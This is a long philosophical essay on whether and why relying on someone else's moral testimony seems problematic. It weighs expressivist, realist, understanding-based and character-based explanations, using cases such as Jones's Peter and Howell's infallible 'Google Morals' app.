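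In 1999, Karen Jones described an adult, Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women he knows object to a man's sexist behaviour, Peter often can't see what they mean, but he takes their word for it because he has reason to think they notice things he misses. This seems better than relying on his own judgment, which would lead him to keep excusing men who treat women badly.

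Peter's deference may not be pure by Hyun's definition. The women probably know more than he does about how such behaviour affects people, and an inability to see sexism is arguably a kind of impairment. But suppose Peter has heard every remark the women have heard, and they have told him how the remarks made them feel. He may still not see why the remarks were demeaning, and it still seems right for him to trust the women. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend the view that people can acquire moral reasons at second hand. They think philosophers have underestimated what is at stake by overlooking how often members of a moral community have to deliberate and decide together. If Peter's group has to vote on whether to admit the man, Peter can't wait until he sees the problem for himself.

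In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, Lerner (2018) adds that people regularly defer to recovering addicts about how to treat addicts, and to war veterans about how to treat prisoners of war. These advisers know what it is like to have experiences that other people may be unable even to imagine. People also take their disputes to an impartial third party who knows no more about the dispute than they do. That looks more like pure deference, although they may only be agreeing to abide by the ruling, without believing it is right.

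Enoch's more general argument in *Moral Deference* starts from the claim that, other things being equal, people are morally obliged to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. Suppose you have to decide tonight whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. You get questions like this right 70% of the time, and your sister, who knows no more about the couple than you do, gets them right 90% of the time. Following her judgment instead of your own would cut your risk of doing the wrong thing from 30% to 10%. It would be self-indulgent to expose your friend to the extra risk just to make up your own mind. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes admirable as well as required.

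### The quasi-realist's dilemma

An emotivist like Ayer can't take any of this at face value. If moral judgments are never true, then your sister isn't right 90% of the time, Peter hasn't missed anything, and there is no risk of acting wrongly. The emotivist therefore seems committed to denying that moral expertise exists. *A plea for moral deference* describes this denial as the most basic objection to deference and rejects it as both mistaken and confused.

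A quasi-realist can agree with everything Enoch says about your sister, but then the quasi-realist has as much reason as a realist to expect deference to seem ordinary. Hyun credits Sliwa with the view that sophisticated noncognitivists therefore have no advantage over realists in explaining the unease. So expressivists seem to face a dilemma: if they deny moral truth and reliability, they can't make sense of legitimate deference, and if they accept them, they lose their explanation of why deference seems odd.

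The second half of this dilemma looks worse the closer quasi-realism comes to realism. Golub, in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, argues that a thoroughgoing minimalist can't distinguish the two views by how they explain what a moral judgment is. If the realist's explanation needs a weighty notion of representation, a minimalist rejects that notion for judgments about chairs as well as judgments about wrongness, so it can't be what makes someone a realist. If the explanation needs only causal contact between moral words and moral facts, it leaves out the many realists who think moral facts don't cause anything. Streumer argues that realists who reduce moral properties to other properties can make the same moves as quasi-realists, and that the remaining difference is unimportant. If these arguments succeed, it is hard to see how expressivism could predict anything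 about deference that realism doesn't.

Fletcher offers a possible solution, because he accepts moral knowledge and attributes the unease to the difficulty of forming sentiments on someone else's word. Hyun grants that some quasi-realists can use this explanation, but they still have to answer his objection about the four-year-old.

Peter trusts the women and votes against the man, but he may feel no resentment, since he still can't see what the man did wrong. If judging that the man acted wrongly consists in resenting him, Peter hasn't made that judgment, and it is misleading to say that he deferred. If Peter *can* make the judgment on the women's word, the expressivist has to explain why you can't make a moral judgment about boxing on Ruth's. So even an expressivist who locates the obstacle in the hearer still faces the dilemma.

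### Flaws that people haven't noticed

Hyun poses another dilemma for anyone who treats the unease as evidence against realism. Either everyone who feels it believes some antirealist theory on which pure moral deference is flawed, or some of them don't. If they all do, a realist can explain the unease by their belief, even if the belief is false. Alice will be nervous about driving if she thinks someone has rigged her car to explode, whether or not anyone has. If some of them don't, antirealism fails to explain why those people are uneasy, because a flaw doesn't usually put people off unless they are aware of it. If the milk in your refrigerator has gone sour without your knowing, its sourness isn't why you don't want any.

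The second possibility is the realistic one, since few people have a metaethical theory. Here Hyun argues convincingly against explanations that depend on people recognising that moral judgments are never true, or that such judgments report the speaker's own attitudes. A convinced realist can feel the unease, though she recognises neither.

Hyun's objection is less convincing against Fletcher's explanation. You can pull a face at sour milk without knowing why milk goes sour. Similarly, you can feel uneasy when you try and fail to resent boxing fans on Ruth's word, without knowing why you failed. Hyun also requires an antirealist explanation to cover everyone who feels the unease, which seems too strict. His own realist explanation allows different flaws to bother people in different cases. An antirealist can accept those flaws and claim only that her theory explains some of the remaining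 unease.

### Expertise as improvement

To make sense of Peter and your sister, a quasi-realist must explain what it is to think that someone is reliable about morality. Simon Blackburn's work suggests an explanation. People have attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes, as well as towards acts. You may distrust your anger at a colleague because you were tired, or admire a friend for noticing when someone feels left out. On this view, to suspect that you are wrong about boxing is to suspect that you would change your attitude if you became better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. To call Ruth more reliable than you is to endorse her way of forming attitudes as an improvement on your own.

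On this account, Peter can regard the women as experts before he agrees with them about the man. He admires their sensitivity to sexism and wishes he had it. Gibbard could instead say that Peter plans to go by the women's verdicts about sexism rather than his own impressions, and that his trust in them consists in this plan.

Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, says that a way of forming judgments is reliable if it systematically produces true ones, its connection with the truth isn't accidental, and nothing in the circumstances undermines that connection. When you hear raindrops and conclude that it is raining, the connection is clear, because the rain causes your belief. An expressivist can't say that the wrongness of boxing causes people to disapprove of it. Sharon Street and others have pressed this point against quasi-realists. If people came to value honesty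 and generosity because these helped their ancestors to cooperate, and moral truth played no part in the process, then any match between their judgments and the truth looks like luck.

Valencia Pacheco replies that moral judgments can be reliable without detecting anything. He treats a moral judgment as true if it is *stable*, meaning it would survive every improvement in coherence, imagination, maturity, sensitivity to detail and so on. A method is then reliable if it improves judgments in ways that bring them closer to stability. For example, thinking about a dispute without favouring your friends removes a bias that would otherwise give you cause to change your mind later. It doesn't put you in contact with rightness the way opening your eyes puts you in contact with a tree. Sanding a table is roughly similar, because it reliably makes the table smooth without detecting smoothness.

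One might object that desires, unlike beliefs, can't be reliable or justified. *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* argues that a noncognitivist who thinks moral judgments work like desires therefore has to explain why people assess them as they assess beliefs. Valencia Pacheco answers that moral inquiry aims at stable judgments, so a person can go about it well or badly. If he is right, the women's record can justify Peter's judgment even though the judgment is an attitude.

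His main example of a reliable method is argument. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber found that people often fail simple reasoning problems alone but do much better in groups, where they have to defend their answers and the best answer tends to win. This probably doesn't give the quasi-realist a new explanation of the unease. If Ruth says only that boxing is wrong, she gives you no argument to examine, so you miss out on the process that makes moral judgments reliable. But Mercier and Sperber's findings cover reasoning in general, and nobody minds believing a theorem on a mathematician's word. Also, if Ruth has argued about boxing with many people, you get the benefit of those arguments by trusting her.

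Another consequence of the theory looks more promising. Valencia Pacheco considers whether two conflicting moral outlooks could both be beyond improvement. If so, Ruth's outlook might be beyond improvement, while yours, after every possible improvement, would still permit boxing. Her judgment would then be a poor guide to what you would end up thinking. Peter is better placed, because he already shares the women's opposition to sexism, and their verdicts probably match what he would think if he were more perceptive. An expressivist could say that deference seems fine when improving your outlook would bring it into line with the adviser's, and strange when you can't tell whether it would.

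This would explain why people prefer to take moral advice from those who share their values. But it fits badly with the quasi-realist's wish to talk of objective moral truth. If boxing is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, you should care whether Ruth is right, and it shouldn't matter whether you would eventually have agreed with her. An expressivist comes closer to relativism the more weight she puts on your eventual outlook.

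### Why accept a moral claim from anybody?

Expressivists face a more basic question about how attitudes pass from one person to another. In *Communication for Expressivists*, Pérez Carballo and Santorio (2016) imagine Anne telling Brad that tax evasion is wrong. If she had told him that Tom evaded taxes last year, Brad might obviously accept it because he wants to learn what the world is like. But expressivists hold that Anne's moral claim doesn't describe the world, so they need another explanation of why Brad would accept it.

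Some expressivists suggest that people talk about morality to coordinate their attitudes. Pérez Carballo and Santorio reply that Anne and Brad could coordinate by flipping a coin, and nobody settles a moral disagreement that way. They argue that people who discuss what is right must presuppose a single standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. An expressivist can then explain why Brad has reason to care who is speaking. If he thinks Anne's attitudes are closer to the standard than his own, he has a reason to adopt hers that he wouldn't have if he only wanted to agree with her.

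They model the conversation with Gibbard's theory of norms. At first, Anne and Brad leave open many complete systems of norms, some of which forbid tax evasion and some of which permit it. Anne's claim is a proposal to eliminate those that permit it. If Brad accepts the proposal, he and Anne eliminate those systems, just as they would eliminate the possibilities in which Tom paid his taxes if she had told him that Tom hadn't.

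This model makes Brad's response to the moral claim as intelligible as his response to the factual one, but it doesn't show that he has made a moral judgment. To accept something, in this sense, is to take it for granted for the purposes of the conversation, which people can do without believing it. Two old friends who both remember that one tried to steal from the other may talk as if it had never happened. Brad could similarly take it for granted over dinner that tax evasion is wrong, and not think so on the way home. To defer morally, he has to keep the attitude after the conversation ends.

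Deference about fashion and etiquette suggests that people can defer without believing in facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes. Hyun imagines asking his wife whether a brown jacket would be unfashionable with the rest of his clothes, and asking a friend whether it would be rude to use someone's first name in an email. Neither adviser knows more of the relevant facts than he does, and neither case seems odd. Hyun uses these cases against constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on the outcome of some process of deliberation. The cases also help expressivists to show that deference doesn't require realism, but they make it more puzzling that *moral* deference seems odd.

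### From 50% to 90%

Enoch's argument also assumes that people can be more or less confident about moral questions, and that what an adviser says can change how confident they are. Suppose you are 50% confident that the death penalty is wrong. Your adviser knows no more of the facts than you do, but she is right 90% of the time, both about practices that are wrong and about those that aren't. She tells you that the death penalty is wrong.

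In 100 cases like this, the practice would be wrong in 50, and she would say so in 45 of them. It would be permissible in the other 50, and she would mistakenly call it wrong in 5. So when she says "wrong" she is right in 45 cases out of 50, and your confidence should rise to 90%. If you had started only 10% confident, the same reasoning would raise it to 50%.

A cognitivist can describe this as an ordinary change of belief. An expressivist has to say what changes when your confidence that the death penalty is wrong goes from 50% to 90%. The obvious candidate is the strength of your disapproval, but that presumably depends on how bad you think the death penalty is, and your adviser said nothing about how bad it is.

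This is a version of a problem that Michael Smith raised in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). Smith distinguishes three dimensions of evaluative judgment, which Lenman (2003) sets out in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. *Certitude* is how confident you are, *importance* is how good or bad you take the thing to be, and *robustness* is how well your confidence would hold up against new information. You can be certain that arriving late for dinner is slightly wrong, but unsure whether abortion is wrong while thinking that, if it is, it is very wrong. Desires vary in strength and in how long they last, so they seem to have one dimension too few to match evaluative judgments.

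If expressivists want to use Enoch's argument, they need a way to represent separately how likely an action is to be wrong and how wrong it would be, because comparing the risks of two actions requires both. If the strength of a single attitude had to represent both, you couldn't distinguish a small chance of doing something terrible from a large chance of doing something slightly rude.

Robustness matters for deference too. If a second adviser, just as reliable as the first and independent of them, told you that the death penalty is permissible, your confidence would fall back to 50%. The confidence of someone who had reached 90% after years of study would probably fall much less. This difference may partly explain why a view held on another person's word seems half-hearted, and it applies equally to factual beliefs.

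Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, solves the problem with two attitudes. To think that the death penalty is wrong is to be *for* disapproving of it. How strongly you are for disapproving is your certitude, and how much disapproval you are for is the importance you attach to the matter. Your adviser's word can then raise your certitude without changing the importance. But it isn't obvious why such attitudes should obey the laws of probability. If you are 90% confident that the death penalty is wrong, you should be 10% confident that it isn't, whereas people can be strongly for two incompatible things, such as a party and a quiet evening. Sepielli argues that any noncognitivist theory with a chance of explaining how moral sentences combine into longer ones, and of handling related problems about probability, can also answer Smith, which is reassuring only if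 some theory can do those things.

Michael Ridge, who first answered Smith in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (2003), offers another reply. According to Valencia Pacheco, Ridge proposed in 2020 that your confidence in a moral claim depends on how much of what you care about you would stake on it. If you are 50% confident that the death penalty is wrong, you would risk losing one unit to gain one if it is wrong, and at 90% you would risk up to nine. On this view, confidence lies in a pattern of choices, so the attitude itself needs no extra dimension. This explains what your confidence consists in after you defer, but we still need an account of reliability to explain why your adviser's word should change it.

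*Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead treats moral uncertainty as a mixture of conflicting attitudes. This fits people who have conflicting feelings about the death penalty, and your adviser's word would presumably make one attitude outweigh the other. But ambivalence and uncertainty can each occur without the other. A mother may be certain that she ought to report her son to the police and still be torn about doing it, while someone who has barely thought about a question may be completely unsure and feel nothing either way.

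On Valencia Pacheco's account, to be 90% confident that the death penalty is wrong is, roughly, to think it 90% likely that this judgment would survive the relevant improvements. This fits the example, because a reliable adviser's word is good evidence about what would survive. But you can expect that you would disapprove of the death penalty if your outlook improved, even though you don't disapprove of it now. You can also be for disapproving of it without yet disapproving, since people are often for things, such as getting up earlier, that they don't manage to do. So two of the best accounts of how testimony changes your confidence allow you to become 90% confident that something is wrong before you disapprove of it.

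### Wanting to do what is right before knowing what it is

Enoch's argument also assumes that people want to avoid acting wrongly even when they don't know which acts are wrong. Lerner argues that noncognitivists have trouble making sense of this. He imagines Delilah, who owns a factory farm. She knows everything about what happens inside it and how it affects the environment, the economy and the people who enjoy the meat, but she has no settled view on whether running it is wrong. She decides to think it over, which seems rational. She can't be trying to find out which option has some non-moral feature she cares about, because she already knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Lerner concludes that she wants to do what is right *as such*, whatever that turns out to be.

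His other example is closer to deference. Painfree has never felt pain and is thinking of torturing some puppies for fun. The village's moral expert tells him that he has never had a certain experience, and that what it is like bears on whether torturing the puppies would be right. A bus hits the expert before he can explain. The village sadist then offers to show Painfree what pain feels like, and Painfree accepts. He can't be acting on a concern about pain, since he doesn't yet know what it is. He accepts because he trusts the expert and wants to do what is right.

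Lerner thinks noncognitivists can't take this desire at face value because they don't believe that moral concepts represent genuine moral properties, so he looks for a substitute. Delilah might want to engage in moral inquiry for its own sake, but that seems odd. She might instead be disposed to do whatever she thinks will make her more likely to act rightly. The noncognitivist then has to explain what this thought is. If it consists in favouring whatever she would do after thinking things over, that is a bizarre thing to favour for its own sake. If it is a belief that thinking things over will make her more likely to do something she already approves of, such as closing the farm, then she has already answered her question and has no reason to ask it.

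A quasi-realist can reply that Delilah is dissatisfied with her own outlook. She cares about the animals and her workers, but she suspects that habit and money have made her careless. So she wants an attitude towards the farm that she could stand by if she were more attentive and less self-interested. She would reject an attitude that came from brainwashing or a blow to the head, so she doesn't simply want whatever she would end up wanting. Lerner warns that a noncognitivist who says something like this may be identifying rightness with a natural property, namely being what one would choose after inquiry. But calling a change an improvement is itself an evaluation, which the quasi-realist also explains by attitudes. Painfree's case is harder because he has no attitude towards pain to improve. But he does have an attitude towards the expert, and he can want his own outlook to respond to whatever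 the expert's responds to.

In any case, the puzzle doesn't favour realism. Lerner argues that it isn't rational to want something for its own sake unless you know its essential nature. If all you know about Vegemite is that it is salty, you can reasonably want to taste it because you like salty things, but not for its own sake. Some realists think that rightness is a natural property whose nature people will fully know only at the end of moral inquiry. Lerner argues that this view makes Delilah's desire irrational now. He thinks realists who take rightness to be a non-natural property have trouble too, because they have to explain how ordinary people could know the nature of something that can't be experienced and doesn't cause anything.

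### Deference as an unfinished judgment

These accounts suggest a middle way for expressivists. The women's word makes Peter confident that the man acted wrongly, and he votes accordingly. But deference leaves out the attitude, so his judgment is incomplete until he disapproves of what the man did. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defends a similar combination without relying on expressivism. When you can't easily learn a moral fact in any other way, it may almost always be true that you should defer, because you would otherwise risk acting wrongly. Learning the fact without deferring can still have been better.

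This view fits the case of the four-year-old well. Her father's word gives her a rule to follow, and it doesn't matter that she lacks some of the feelings now, because he expects them to develop as she grows up. The view also explains why relying on a friend's word about the arctic foxes seems worse after twenty years than on the first day. And it lets the expressivist accept Enoch's argument, because an incomplete judgment can still reduce your risk of wronging someone.

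It is hard to say what state of mind Peter is in before he acquires the attitude. He can call his view true, reason from it, become more confident of it when another woman agrees, and act on it, which is most of what people expect of a moral belief. A hybrid theorist can say that he has a moral belief and lacks only the sentiment. A pure expressivist has to say that he has a different attitude, such as being for disapproving or planning to follow the women's verdicts. She can say this, but she then has to admit that people can acquire this attitude fairly easily on someone's word, and that it functions in most ways like a moral judgment.

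The middle way also implies that Peter's deference should stop seeming incomplete once he has the attitude. Whether it does depends on how he gets the attitude. If he comes to resent the man because he finally notices how the man talks over women in meetings, nothing seems to be missing. But he might resent the man just as strongly the moment the women say that the man deserves it, while still having no idea what the man did wrong. Peter would then have the attitude, but his state of mind would seem stranger than before.

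## What remains odd when the moral adviser is never wrong

Peter has good reason to trust the women, but they could still be mistaken about the man. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell imagines an adviser that makes no mistakes. He relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. The imagined adviser is a second app, Google Morals, which gives the correct answer to any moral question you type in. You would no longer have to weigh the taste of a steak against the suffering of a cow, or agonise over pushing a fat man in front of a trolley to save five people. Howell still thinks something is wrong with forming moral beliefs this way.

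If people are uneasy about moral deference because advisers often get things wrong, they should stop being uneasy when the adviser is never wrong. Disagreement shouldn't matter either, since the user knows which side is right, and she doesn't have to search for an expert. The app isn't her peer, so Davia and Palmira's explanation doesn't apply. To exclude lying as well, Howell imagines a brain scanner that reveals what another person really believes. Adopting that person's moral beliefs from the scan still seems problematic to him.

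Howell separates deferring in belief from deferring in action. If he has a shaky sense of style, he can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about how it looks. But it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he can't see it. You can usually separate the two with moral advice as well, by doing what your sister recommends while remaining undecided about whether she is right. You can't do this with Google Morals, because if you know the app is never wrong, reading its answer settles whether it is right.

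The stipulation also makes Enoch's argument for acting on moral advice as strong as possible, since following the app eliminates your risk of acting wrongly. Ignoring the app when deciding whether to turn off a relative's ventilator would be reckless. Howell can accept this, because he thinks the remaining flaw is in the person who defers rather than in what she does.

### A belief cut off from character

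Howell adopts Julia Annas's broadly Aristotelian view that a virtue is a lasting disposition to act and feel in certain ways. A generous woman gives when she should, is glad to do it, and believes that she ought to help people in need. Her beliefs and feelings also support one another. Suppose a man learns from Google Morals that he ought to give away a tenth of his income. He believes it and sets up the payments, but he resents every one of them. His belief is true, but it isn't connected to any concern for the people who get the money. Howell says that such beliefs lack *subjective integration*.

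Part of the flaw may exist before the person uses the app. Someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad presumably lacks feelings that most people have, whereas someone who has to look up the route from New York to Boston lacks only information. Other flaws result from accepting the app's answer. Howell discusses someone who learns only that infanticide is less wrong in one distant society than elsewhere. She doesn't know whether this is because people there face desperate conditions or because they are less than human, so she can't tell what else to conclude about them. She may also fail to notice that the only good reasons for her new belief would undermine some of her existing beliefs.

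Howell doesn't think acting well requires warm feelings. Kant described a man so overwhelmed by his own sorrows that he feels nothing for others, but who still helps them out of duty. Howell can agree that this man's action has moral worth, and say only that he would be a better person if he also cared.

In her survey of the debate, Hills replies that beliefs can be isolated however people acquire them. Someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much, or find stem cell research obviously acceptable without connecting this to any other moral view. A belief acquired from someone else may fit in well with a person's other beliefs. Howell can answer that deference makes isolation more likely. That is probably true, but if isolation is what bothers people, an isolated intuition should bother them as much as an isolated answer from an app, and it doesn't seem to.

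### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Nickel (2001), in *Moral Testimony and its Authority*, argued that a morally good action has to be based on recognizing the moral reasons for it. Hills developed this idea into an account of moral understanding. To understand why a lie is wrong, you need to be able to follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in your own words, and conclude from the reasons that it is wrong. You also need to be able to draw conclusions in similar cases where the reasons are slightly different.

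In one of Hills's examples, a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself. You don't know what to do, so you ask your parish priest. He tells you it is acceptable, and you help her. Hills grants that you may now know that it was acceptable and may have meant well. But you didn't base your judgment on whatever made it acceptable, perhaps her suffering or her settled wish to die. Your action therefore lacks full *moral worth*, the credit an act earns when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Replacing the priest with Google Morals doesn't help. You could be surer that the act is acceptable, but that fact isn't one of the reasons that make it acceptable.

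You also can't judge the next case if you don't know what made it acceptable to help the first friend. Suppose another friend makes the same request, but she is depressed and her illness is treatable. You can't tell whether these differences matter. This is a serious handicap if you relied on a priest who has since died, but a smaller one if you can consult the app again. You would still have to notice that there was something to ask. A man who talks over women in meetings won't look up whether he should stop if it never occurs to him that he is doing anything wrong. Howell suggests in a footnote that the idea of someone who defers on *every* moral matter may be incoherent, since she would need a sophisticated moral sensibility to recognise moral matters, and whether to defer seems to be one of them.

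Howell doubts that deference prevents people from acting for the right reasons. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which Howell considers the right reason. Hills could reply that lying is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, and that Sally may not know this. Sally's motive is better than Bobby's, but she would still lack most honest people's understanding of why lying is wrong.

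Sliwa argues that what is missing comes from the person's ignorance, not her deference. If you don't know what to do and ask a reliable adviser because you want to do the right thing, your asking has moral worth. If you ignored the adviser to earn more credit for your action, you would deserve blame even if you guessed correctly. Sliwa compares worrying about this credit to asking whether a weak swimmer deserves full credit for saving a child by calling to a friend to jump in. The argument is persuasive about what to do, but it leaves open that it would have been better to see for yourself why the act was right, just as it would have been better to be a strong swimmer.

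Two of Howell's characters are meant to show that a lack of understanding doesn't fully explain what seems wrong with moral deference. Sam has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He asks Google Morals whether utilitarianism or its rival is true, learns that utilitarianism is, and concludes that he should cut up a healthy man and use his organs to save five others. Sam can explain this verdict as well as anyone, but he still seems slightly defective. Ursula is bad at explaining herself and can't follow sophisticated explanations from others, but she seems admirable because she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

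Sam is a weak counterexample because he doesn't understand why utilitarianism is true, which is what he asked the app about. Ursula is a better one, but her case mainly shows that Hills's list of abilities is too intellectual. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also criticises Hills's conception as too narrow. It proposes instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that first-hand experience is important for achieving it. Ursula could have plenty of understanding in this sense.

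Fileva raises a harder problem. Most people judge some versions of the trolley case differently from others, and even philosophers struggle to say what the relevant difference is. Yet few people think they should stop trusting their intuitions until they can explain them. If a lack of understanding were enough to make a moral judgment seem improper, these intuitive judgments should seem improper too. Hills's best answer is probably that people can respond intuitively to the reasons in a case even when they can't state them, whereas someone who reads a bare verdict on a screen isn't responding to those reasons. This answer brings Hills's account closer to Howell's, because Ursula's responsiveness to reasons is part of her character.

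### Deferring now and understanding later

Hills replies to Howell that a person can use the app today and think about the question tomorrow, and asks why anyone shouldn't take the first step and at least have a true moral judgment. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes a similar point against Hills's own view, arguing that even if testimony provides only knowledge, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by disregarding it. Sliwa compares moral learning to learning to read X-rays, where a doctor does well to ask a more experienced supervisor about the cases she is unsure of.

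Knutzen's arctic fox example already suggested that later thinking about a belief matters more than how the belief began. He adds that if you woke in the night believing that eating meat is wrong, and later found that the best reasons supported this, nobody would care where the belief came from.

Hills thinks that to form a judgment through your own understanding, you typically have to suspend your existing belief and reopen the question. Users of Google Morals can't sincerely reopen a question when they know they have the correct answer. But they can still ask *why* it is correct. Students do this when they look up an answer in the back of a mathematics book and then try to reach it themselves, and knowing the answer helps them notice their mistakes.

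Once you understand why the answer is correct, you have stopped deferring, because your belief no longer depends on the app. Howell and Fileva both make this point about testimony in general. So "defer now, understand later" shows only that the flaws Hills and Howell describe in deferred beliefs can be temporary, and that someone who defers in an emergency needn't be any worse for it in the long run.

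### Which explanations survive

| Proposed source of the unease | Whether it applies to a user of Google Morals |
| --- | --- |
| The adviser may be wrong or lying | No |
| People disagree, and experts are hard to identify | No |
| The adviser is only a peer | No |
| There are no moral truths to learn | No, since the app gives true answers |
| The user shouldn't have needed to ask | Yes, for easy questions |
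| The user lacks the feeling that goes with the judgment | Yes |
| The user doesn't grasp the reasons | Yes, until she works them out |
| The belief is isolated from her character | Yes, until she integrates it |

Sliwa's explanation from moral ignorance, in the fifth row, still applies because stipulating that the adviser is never wrong doesn't make the user any less ignorant. A user who had to ask whether torturing babies is wrong would be as alarming as Dave was. So the test has to use hard questions, such as whether to help a dying friend end her life. The unease seems weaker in those cases, but some of it remains.

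The sixth row is Fletcher's explanation. Against the understanding account, he argues that pure moral deference is extremely rare and that people are unlikely to avoid it out of concern for the moral worth of their actions. He compares pure moral deference to wishful thinking, which is an odd way to form a belief even if nobody ever acts on that belief.

Google Morals helps to distinguish the two accounts. If moral judgments are feelings that people can't easily acquire on someone's word, users should struggle to make the judgments the app recommends. If Hills and Howell are right, users should form the beliefs easily but still lack something afterwards. The second prediction seems more likely. A man who knew the app was never wrong, and who read there that eating meat is wrong, would surely come to believe it, even if he still enjoyed meat and felt no guilt.

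If the app also explained its verdict and convinced him, he would be in the same position as Fileva's reader of Singer, whose lack of feeling bothers nobody. So the unease seems to come more from his lack of reasons than from his lack of feeling.

### Whether an expressivist can accept the stipulation

Howell assumes in his test that moral judgments can be objectively true. An emotivist who denies this can't accept the stipulation. A quasi-realist can call the app's answers true, but she may have a subtler problem. If trusting a moral adviser means endorsing the adviser's way of forming attitudes, then calling an app infallible seems to commit her in advance to attitudes she can't yet name, produced by a method she knows nothing about.

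Gibbard's theory shows why this commitment is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the only open questions are whether the app's verdict on watching boxing is "wrong" or "permissible", and whether to adopt a plan that rules out watching it or one that allows it. That makes four combinations of verdict and plan. Accepting that the app is never wrong excludes the two combinations in which the verdict and the plan conflict. Both plans are still open, so the expressivist hasn't committed herself to anything about boxing. If she then reads the verdict "wrong", the only combination left includes the plan that rules out watching.

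A realist's commitment has the same structure. He also accepts in advance that boxing is wrong if that is the app's verdict. Neither the realist nor the expressivist has to think that the app *makes* boxing wrong, any more than a reliable thermometer makes a patient feverish.

The stipulation causes more trouble for expressivists who identify moral judgments with feelings. A user could reason that the app's moral verdicts are always true, that its verdict is that boxing is wrong, and that boxing is therefore wrong. Anyone who accepts both premises should accept the conclusion. If the conclusion expresses a feeling like resentment, a user might accept the premises, see that the conclusion follows, and still be unable to accept it. But people wouldn't find this step difficult. Someone who read the verdict and said "So boxing is wrong after all. I'd never have guessed" would make sense, even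 if she felt no different about boxing. The expressivist can say that she, like Peter, has taken on some other attitude, such as a plan. But then the difficulty of acquiring the feeling no longer explains why her deference seems odd.

### Whether to trust a reaction to an infallible app

Nobody has used anything like Google Morals, so people may be reacting to something other than the case described. The philosopher Mark Heller suggested to Howell that readers bring in their own knowledge that people disagree about morality and that experts are hard to identify, even when the person in the example has no such problem. Howell answers that this might explain everyday reactions, but not the judgment that something is still wrong once we stipulate that the adviser is an expert.

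That answer seems too quick. People can be frightened on a glass floor even when they know it will hold them. Similarly, a lifetime of unreliable moral advice could leave readers uneasy about the app even if the story stipulates that it is never wrong.

Readers probably can't fully accept the stipulation that the app is never wrong. Suppose you are 99.9% confident that torturing animals for fun is wrong, and the app errs once in every 1,000 answers. If it said this was permissible, you should be 50% confident that it had made a mistake. If it never erred, you would have to become certain that torturing animals for fun is permissible. Almost everyone would instead conclude that the app was broken. People would react similarly to a supposedly infallible calculator that showed 2 + 2 = 5, so this reaction isn't peculiar to morality. But it suggests that readers trust the app only while its answers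 seem reasonable, and so don't fully treat it as infallible.

One way to check for tacit doubt is to ask the same app a disputed factual question, such as who ordered a famous assassination. Historians disagree about this too, and most readers can't tell who is right. Yet believing an infallible app about the assassination seems fine, which suggests that leftover worries about disagreement don't explain all of the unease about its moral verdicts. The comparison isn't perfect, because readers can imagine how an app might find out who gave the order, perhaps by searching old records, but may have no idea how it could find out whether abortion is wrong.

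Howell also gives a case without futuristic technology. A man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, and he sensibly believes it again. He has also forgotten his values, and he discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. Adopting that belief because he once held it seems problematic. He has little reason to fear that his former self was trying to manipulate him, and Howell argues that any doubt about his former self's judgment would be a reason to doubt his present judgment too. The man might reasonably wonder whether his former self was prejudiced. But even if he found diaries showing that he had thought about abortion carefully and fairly, it would still seem better to read their arguments than just to adopt their conclusion.

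## Whether the unease is a moral norm that any metaethics can accept

The man with amnesia would do better to read the arguments in his diaries than to copy their conclusion, but this may be a moral judgment about him and not a comment on his evidence. Blanchard (2019), in *Moral realism and reliance on moral testimony*, uses this possibility to object to arguments from the unease against realism. These arguments usually include the premise that moral deference is inappropriate. Blanchard replies that it can be inappropriate in two ways, only one of which would be a problem for realists.

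### Epistemic and moral inappropriateness

Blanchard compares two cases. In the first, Eleazar, an Orthodox Jew, wants to know whether two foods have the same status under Jewish dietary law. He could work it out with some study, but he asks his friend Esther, whom he considers reliable about such things. She says that both foods are kosher, and he believes her. In the second case, Eleazar wants to know whether men and women have equal moral status. He could work this out too, but he asks Esther and believes her when she says that they do. His deference seems inappropriate only in the second case.

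Something can be epistemically inappropriate, meaning that it is a bad way to form beliefs, or it can be morally inappropriate. Constant surveillance is an excellent way to learn what your neighbour does all day, but it violates his privacy. Acquiring a false belief to save someone's life could be morally fine, though it is a bad way to manage your beliefs.

If realism is true, Esther's word can be good evidence about morality. It doesn't follow that Eleazar may, morally speaking, settle the question by asking her, just as it doesn't follow from a camera's working well that you may film your neighbour with it. So the argument against realism uses "appropriate" in two senses. If realism is true, moral deference should be *epistemically* appropriate, but the cases suggest only that it is *morally* inappropriate, and both can be true.

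Blanchard compares this to a bad argument against evidentialism, roughly the view that people should base their beliefs on evidence alone. If evidentialism is true, the argument goes, it is inappropriate to believe something just because the belief would be useful. But sometimes it isn't, such as when a patient's confidence will help her recover. So evidentialism is false. An evidentialist can reply that she meant only *epistemically* inappropriate, and that the patient's evidence still doesn't support the belief.

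An antirealist could avoid the equivocation by insisting that moral deference is epistemically inappropriate too. Blanchard gives three reasons to doubt this. First, nothing in the cases prevents Eleazar from forming a true, justified belief. If he can learn from Esther that matzo is unleavened, he should also be able to learn from her that stealing is wrong, unless we assume from the start that moral claims aren't true in the ordinary way. Second, people react differently when someone plainly lacks knowledge. If you read the correct time off a stopped clock, people say you didn't know the time, but they don't think worse of you. In the deference cases, they find fault with Eleazar or his conduct. Third, the best explanations philosophers have offered for the unease appeal to moral or practical values, such as moral understanding and autonomy.

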